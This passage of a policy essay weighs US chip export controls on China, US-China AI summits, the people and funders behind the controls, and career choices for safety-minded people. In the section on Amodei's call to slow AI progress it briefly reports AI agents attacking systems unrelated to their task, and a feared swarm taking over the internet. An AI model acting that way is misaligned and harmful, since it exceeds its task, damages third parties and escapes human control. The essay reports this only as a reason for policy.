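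The American lead in models is much smaller than these ratios might suggest. Brookings estimates that Chinese models are "several months or more" behind, and Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead. By Alexander's conversion, a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of at least a year. Anthropic attributes the smaller lead to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the policy hard to fault, because a large gap would be evidence that controls work and a small gap is a reason to tighten them.

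The controls also did not create the whole lead. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, far more than Chinese companies could have matched even with unrestricted access to chips. Brookings lists limited capital alongside the controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories. Better evidence that the controls matter comes from executives at the laboratories, some of whom say that compute is their main constraint and that export controls are the reason. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The controls very likely extended the lead, but this evidence does not show by how many months.

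Anthropic's paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the United States has the leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI. In the second, Washington does nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that such a close contest would discourage caution. Amodei gave ChinaTalk the same warning, and in both cases Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy. The first scenario includes no American slowdown. US companies keep releasing much stronger models, and the government helps sell them around the world.

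Whether a lead of 12 months or more is attainable depends heavily on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, has argued that the controls on chipmaking equipment were the sound part of the policy, and that Washington then drifted towards controlling the chips themselves. Rhodium's numbers give this argument some support. Tighter controls on chips and compute raise the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only from 3 to 5 if it grows fast, and equipment controls help determine how fast it grows.

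Controls on chipmaking machines are also easier to enforce. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they need constant servicing. China has never had one, because the Dutch government began blocking their export in 2019 under American pressure. Some of China's present difficulty in making chips therefore predates the 2022 rules. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on the older generation of machines and their maintenance too. But such controls take years to have an effect, so anyone who shares Amodei's 2030 forecast has more reason to care about chips that are already for sale.

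### The easing and three summits

If restrictions cause hostility, lifting some of them should reduce it. The Trump administration's chip policy offers a rough test. The administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. After the president's December announcement about the more powerful H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in January 2026 under which it reviews licence applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming denial.

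Chinese officials showed little gratitude when the US eased controls. Soon after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200. If he is right, the easing gave China little extra compute. It also provided little support for the theory, favored by Nvidia, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

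Relations between Trump and President Xi Jinping improved. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug at the third meeting. By early September the two had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. In Washington they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported both these steps and the judgement that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

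These agreements are useful, and an incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. The two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when President Biden was still tightening the controls, so talks did not require easing them.

The easing also can't be separated from the trade negotiations around it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that the H20 reversal was part of an agreement over rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. The 2026 meetings produced a Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Both leaders had reasons to get along that were unrelated to chips. A consultant in Shenzhen told Ng that the two sides might start with farm goods, because progress there was easier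 than on AI or semiconductors and could build trust.

Washington didn't ease consistently, either. Within weeks of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules. China's commerce ministry accused it of abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department issued its largest new restriction of Trump's second term. The rule covered the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips, and required licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

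China's foreign ministry called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It also complained that the rule went against understandings the two sides had reached. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

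This sequence only partly fits either side's view in the forum argument about leverage and trust. The sceptic expected easing to restore some trust, and the warmer meetings fit that, but they continued after Washington tightened the rules again. The specialist thought the controls had already done their main diplomatic damage, yet each new rule drew another complaint. Chinese leaders appear willing to denounce the controls and negotiate anyway, at least over modest agreements that require them to give up little. A pacing deal would require them to give up far more, and nobody has yet tested whether resentment of the controls would hinder one.

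### A slowdown and a blockade in one essay

Amodei came close to a public test of that question on 12 September 2026, twelve days before the planned start of the Washington summit, when he called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His second was a recent incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

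He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they complied.

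In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation. He wrote that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Amodei links the two requests because a larger lead leaves room to slow down. But a Chinese reader would see them as a request to cooperate in falling further behind, the kind of offer Salib expects China to refuse.

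Asked about the essay on 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. An editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In a *Global Times* news report, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

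Some coverage made the official reaction look stronger than it was. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented a commerce ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei. But that statement was about the distillation accusations, and the ministry issued it on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. The only official reply to Amodei on record is a fairly mild foreign ministry comment that did not reject a slowdown.

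Still, the chip proposals gave Chinese commentators an easy reason to dismiss the safety proposals, and most of those quoted used it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute was more neutral, telling the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The two governments still agreed on the incident channel two weeks after the essay. It is unclear whether Beijing would have welcomed a call to slow down without the chip proposals, since nobody of similar standing has made one. In November, Amodei (2026) praised the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

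### The race argument against American safety rules

Critics of hawkish advocacy also worry about its effect on domestic regulation, whose opponents often cite China. In 2018, before the chip controls, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the China argument may not have been decisive.

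The argument that AI rules would hold America back against China has had more visible success in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, said R1 proved the decision right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The administration's AI Action Plan that July opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and recommended removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet the White House later published an accord with the industry that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

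Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce the US advantage over China. The tests in recent state bills might cost a company $25 million, he estimated, against at least $25 billion to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that the true cost, including delays, was perhaps ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. If stricter rules later doubled that to 2%, a tenfold advantage over China would fall to about 9.8. Selling China advanced chips could reduce it to 2. Sacks nonetheless used the race with China as an argument against safety rules while favouring chip sales to China, as did Nvidia's allies more generally. This weakens the claim that chip controls are to blame for the race argument, since some of the people who used it most effectively wanted the controls gone.

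Talk of an AI race may do more damage in China than the controls. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to its opening line about global dominance and said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

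## Who shaped the policy, and what this means for careers

Anyone who blames safety-motivated people for speeding up the race must first show that those people changed American policy. Public records show who held which job and who argued for what, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without them.

### The offices and the money

In 2021 an official US commission, the National Security Commission on AI, called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment to restrict China's chipmaking. According to Transformer, the commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, also wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Defense Department and AI companies. Jason Matheny, one of its members, was the founding director of CSET and had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which produced the 2013 race model. In September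 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. He worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, and now runs RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government.

Jacob Davis's 2023 article in Jacobin collected much of this record. Davis also described Saif Khan, who wrote repeatedly at CSET in favour of chip controls. Khan's co-authors included Carrick Flynn, who had come from the same Oxford institute. In March 2021 Khan told the Senate that the United States should impose such controls and also look for ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom". A month later he joined the National Security Council. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including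 Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Chhabra and Buchanan became technology advisers in the White House.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded much of this network. The 2023 Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before the centre's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which made up almost all of CSET's funding. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. It also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. CSET and RAND said that funders did not influence their conclusions, and Horizon said it did not screen applicants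 for belief in long-term AI risks. The investigation was mainly about proposals to license AI developers, and did not show that the money led anyone to take a particular position on chips.

The dates rule out some of these links. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The RAND grants came a year later, and the first Horizon fellows almost certainly arrived too late to influence that decision, though both could have influenced later rules. Davis also named Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, as an important advocate from CSET, but Wolf joined the centre only in February 2022. Matheny, Khan, their White House colleagues and CSET's early research are more likely to have influenced the decision.

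### Did they change the policy?

The best evidence that they shaped the policy is a dispute inside the government. The Treasury Department expected China to respond to the controls by making its own chips. A history of Biden's China policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts this view with research by CSET and Schmidt's commission, which found that China would struggle to do so because it lacked the expertise to build the necessary machines, and those machines relied on American technology. The October 2022 rules cut off both chips and equipment, which by that reasoning would set China back seriously.

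That makes it plausible that CSET's work influenced the design of the controls, but it doesn't show that the research was decisive. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who wrote the history, interviewed 33 former officials and warn that some may have exaggerated their own importance. The research could also persuade officials who had never worried about losing control of AI.

Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, gave a military reason for the export controls. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he compared having the best chips to having better radar than an adversary. The aim was to slow China's development of AI for military use. Estevez also saw the policy as a continuation of work under the first Trump administration, when deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger and others worked to stop ASML from selling its most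 advanced machines to China.

Chhabra's public explanations were also about national advantage. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the question was how long the United States and its allies could keep their lead in chipmaking. The Carnegie history quotes him saying that America was finally pushing back in a "tech war" that China had waged for decades. It also notes that the administration added AI safety to its efforts to agree on guardrails with China only late in its term.

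Officials might emphasise military reasons because these are easier to defend in public. Transformer reports that the prospect of AGI was part of the motive, but that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the first rules. Alternatively, the two motives may have merged. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed into a worry about China. People who began with safety concerns could have ended up making the same case as the military planners.

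The US would probably have adopted some form of chip controls without CSET, given what the first Trump administration had already done. People from CSET may well have sped up the controls or made them target China's weak points better. Jacobin made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, but its evidence of jobs and publications cannot establish that.

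### Companies and the race story

Schmidt's commission was only one source of the idea that America was in a race. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author. They traced how technology companies invoked a race with China and which policies the companies asked for when they did. The article's examples come from newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and the companies' submissions to government.

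In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

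Transformer has a conflict of interest here. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, is Transformer's editor. Coefficient Giving might benefit from an account that blames companies for the race story, because its grantees face the same accusation. But the article discloses the funding and lists CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have influenced Biden's advisers.

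Companies' statements show who promoted the argument about competition with China and who stood to gain from it, but not how often it worked. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington gets it done. But a senior Biden official told Carnegie that, apart from the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories, the argument "didn't tend to move people that much".

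The companies' motives also explain race talk and public spending better than they explain chip controls. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, called them "misguided". A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed strengthening them. These companies wanted America to win by selling more technology abroad. David Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Anthropic, however, had a commercial interest in the controls.

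Safety advocates who support controls therefore face criticism from some of their own colleagues, who accuse them of feeding a race, and from the chip industry and its allies, who accuse them of helping China build a rival industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, attacked the premise behind much of their work by calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI's progress since then has made it hard to defend the claim that the idea was proven wrong. The chip industry's argument does not depend on whether AGI is near, because a Chinese chip industry could grow either way.

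### What insiders say about one another

People inside the movement disagree about how hawkish its policy specialists are. In the November 2024 forum thread, Habryka passed on a rumour that many of those close to Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for years, and that several leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. Habryka thought this was about 50% likely to be true and asked the leaders to state their positions. The rumour is weak evidence about any particular person.

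Habryka was more confident, at about 80%, that Anthropic had long justified making more capable models by the need to beat China. Habryka had heard this from many people. A 2024 essay by Amodei gives the claim some support. In it, he described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, in which allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The essay does not show what Anthropic's leaders said in private when they founded the company.

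Dicentra defended CSET by saying that its researchers had debunked inflated fears of Chinese AI. This is better evidence than a rumour because anyone can check it against what CSET published. Dicentra also conceded that some of the people involved wanted "overwhelming dominance" over China, but without heavy investment in American AI. Another participant praised Helen Toner for writing against hawkishness, but recalled hearing very hawkish opinions from many people worried about existential risk at a recent conference in Las Vegas. All of these recollections could be accurate, because a community can include both hawks and critics of hawkishness, and a person can oppose exaggerated fears while supporting controls.

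Habryka suspected that people mostly became hawkish after moving to Washington, where being seen as soft on China was damaging. It was especially hard to tell officials there that AI would be extremely powerful but that there was no urgency to beat China to it. Another participant offered a simpler explanation, that beating China had been the mainstream view in the movement shortly before ChatGPT and some people had not changed their minds. Comparing what the same people thought before and after they moved would help distinguish the two explanations, but the thread contains only impressions.

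### Whether to call controls AI safety

In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian described American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and assumed their listeners would support it. Qian argued that calling this work "AI safety" makes it harder to cooperate with China on other safety problems. A Chinese researcher who hears the term used for a policy of holding China back has reason to distrust the next proposal called "AI safety".

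The reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, agrees that the researchers made a mistake by not asking who would hold powerful AI. They had reasoned that everyone wants to avoid extinction, that fewer holders would make extinction less likely, and that everyone should therefore support controls. The reply still considers controls a safety policy and argues that they can coexist with cooperation, because different organisations usually handle each. The US government and RAND work on restrictions, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. Some of this cooperation, on companies' safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force.

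This is a good answer to the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible. It is less reassuring for someone planning a career, because people keep their publication record when they change organisations. Advocates can also easily grant Qian's request by calling the policy "export controls" when they speak to Chinese colleagues, without giving up any part of it.

### Four jobs compared

The reply advises people who work on chip controls to learn about China as well as chips, to live there for as long as they can, and to listen more than they speak. That advice is probably easiest to follow early, before a government post makes long stays in China awkward. It doesn't settle whether to work on chip controls at all. The table gives a rough judgement of how that job compares with three others.

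| Job | What happens without this person | Pressure to use race rhetoric | Later work with Chinese counterparts | Ability to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-control analyst | A think tank can probably hire someone similar; government enforcement may stay short of staff | High | Harder after a public record of arguing for restrictions | Moderate |
| Researcher on verifying agreements | Some of the work may not happen | Moderate | Easier, since both countries would need the results | Good |
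| Organiser of US-China dialogues | Contacts and trust may take years to replace | Low, but critics may call the work naive | Central to the job | Limited if contacts in China complicate a security clearance |
| Generalist in Congress | Another applicant fills the post, perhaps with less technical knowledge | High on bills about China | Little effect unless they become known for such bills | Very good |

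Another chip-control analyst probably adds less now than when CSET began. Few people then understood both AI and the chip supply chain, so one good paper could influence an argument inside the government. Now several think tanks and Anthropic publish detailed analyses. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a greater need for people. Estevez said its roughly 175 enforcement officers were not enough to stop smuggling, and that it had since lost experienced staff. Chris McGuire, a prominent defender of the controls, spent more than a decade as a career official before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. Someone who wants the controls to work may do more good by working in enforcement than by writing another paper in their favour.

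Generalists in Congress have less control over what they work on. Senators' offices told Politico that the senators made the decisions and that senior staff supervised the Horizon fellows. A fellow who wants to discuss the risk of losing control of AI may work for a senator who wants a bill about beating China. Dialogue organisers face political criticism instead. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

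### One choice worked through

Suppose someone can either argue for tighter chip controls at a think tank or design inspections for a pacing deal at a research group. To use invented figures, suppose tighter controls would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the defenders are right, but raise it by 1 point if the critics are right. A workable inspection scheme would lower the risk by 10 points if both governments wanted a deal. With a 10% chance that they do, it would lower the risk by 1 point on average. Given these figures, the choice depends on how likely the defenders are to be right and how likely both governments are to want a deal.

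| Who is right about controls | Value of tighter controls | Value of an inspection scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 2 points | 1 point |
| Critics | −1 point | 1 point |

If the person is equally likely to make the difference in either job, the analyst job is better under the defenders' assumptions and the inspection job is better under the critics'. Someone unsure who is right can weight the two views by how likely each is to be right. With a 60% chance that the defenders are right, tighter controls are worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 points, compared with 1 point for inspections. The analyst job is better only if that chance is above two-thirds.

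The answer also depends on who would take the job otherwise. If the think tank has other strong applicants, so that this person is only half as likely to make a difference there, the analyst job is worth no more than the research job, even to someone certain that the defenders are right. If the research group has plenty of applicants and the think tank has few, supporters of chip controls have more reason to take the analyst job. A critic would still turn it down, because being more effective in a job they consider harmful would do more harm.

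People who support export controls mainly as leverage have another reason to consider the inspection job. Leverage might persuade China to negotiate, but an agreement is worth much less if neither side can check that the other is complying. Knowledge of chips is useful in both jobs, so someone could start with inspections and move to export controls if the case for controls grew stronger. The reverse is also possible, but Chinese negotiators may be slow to trust an inspection scheme from someone who spent years arguing that China should have fewer chips.
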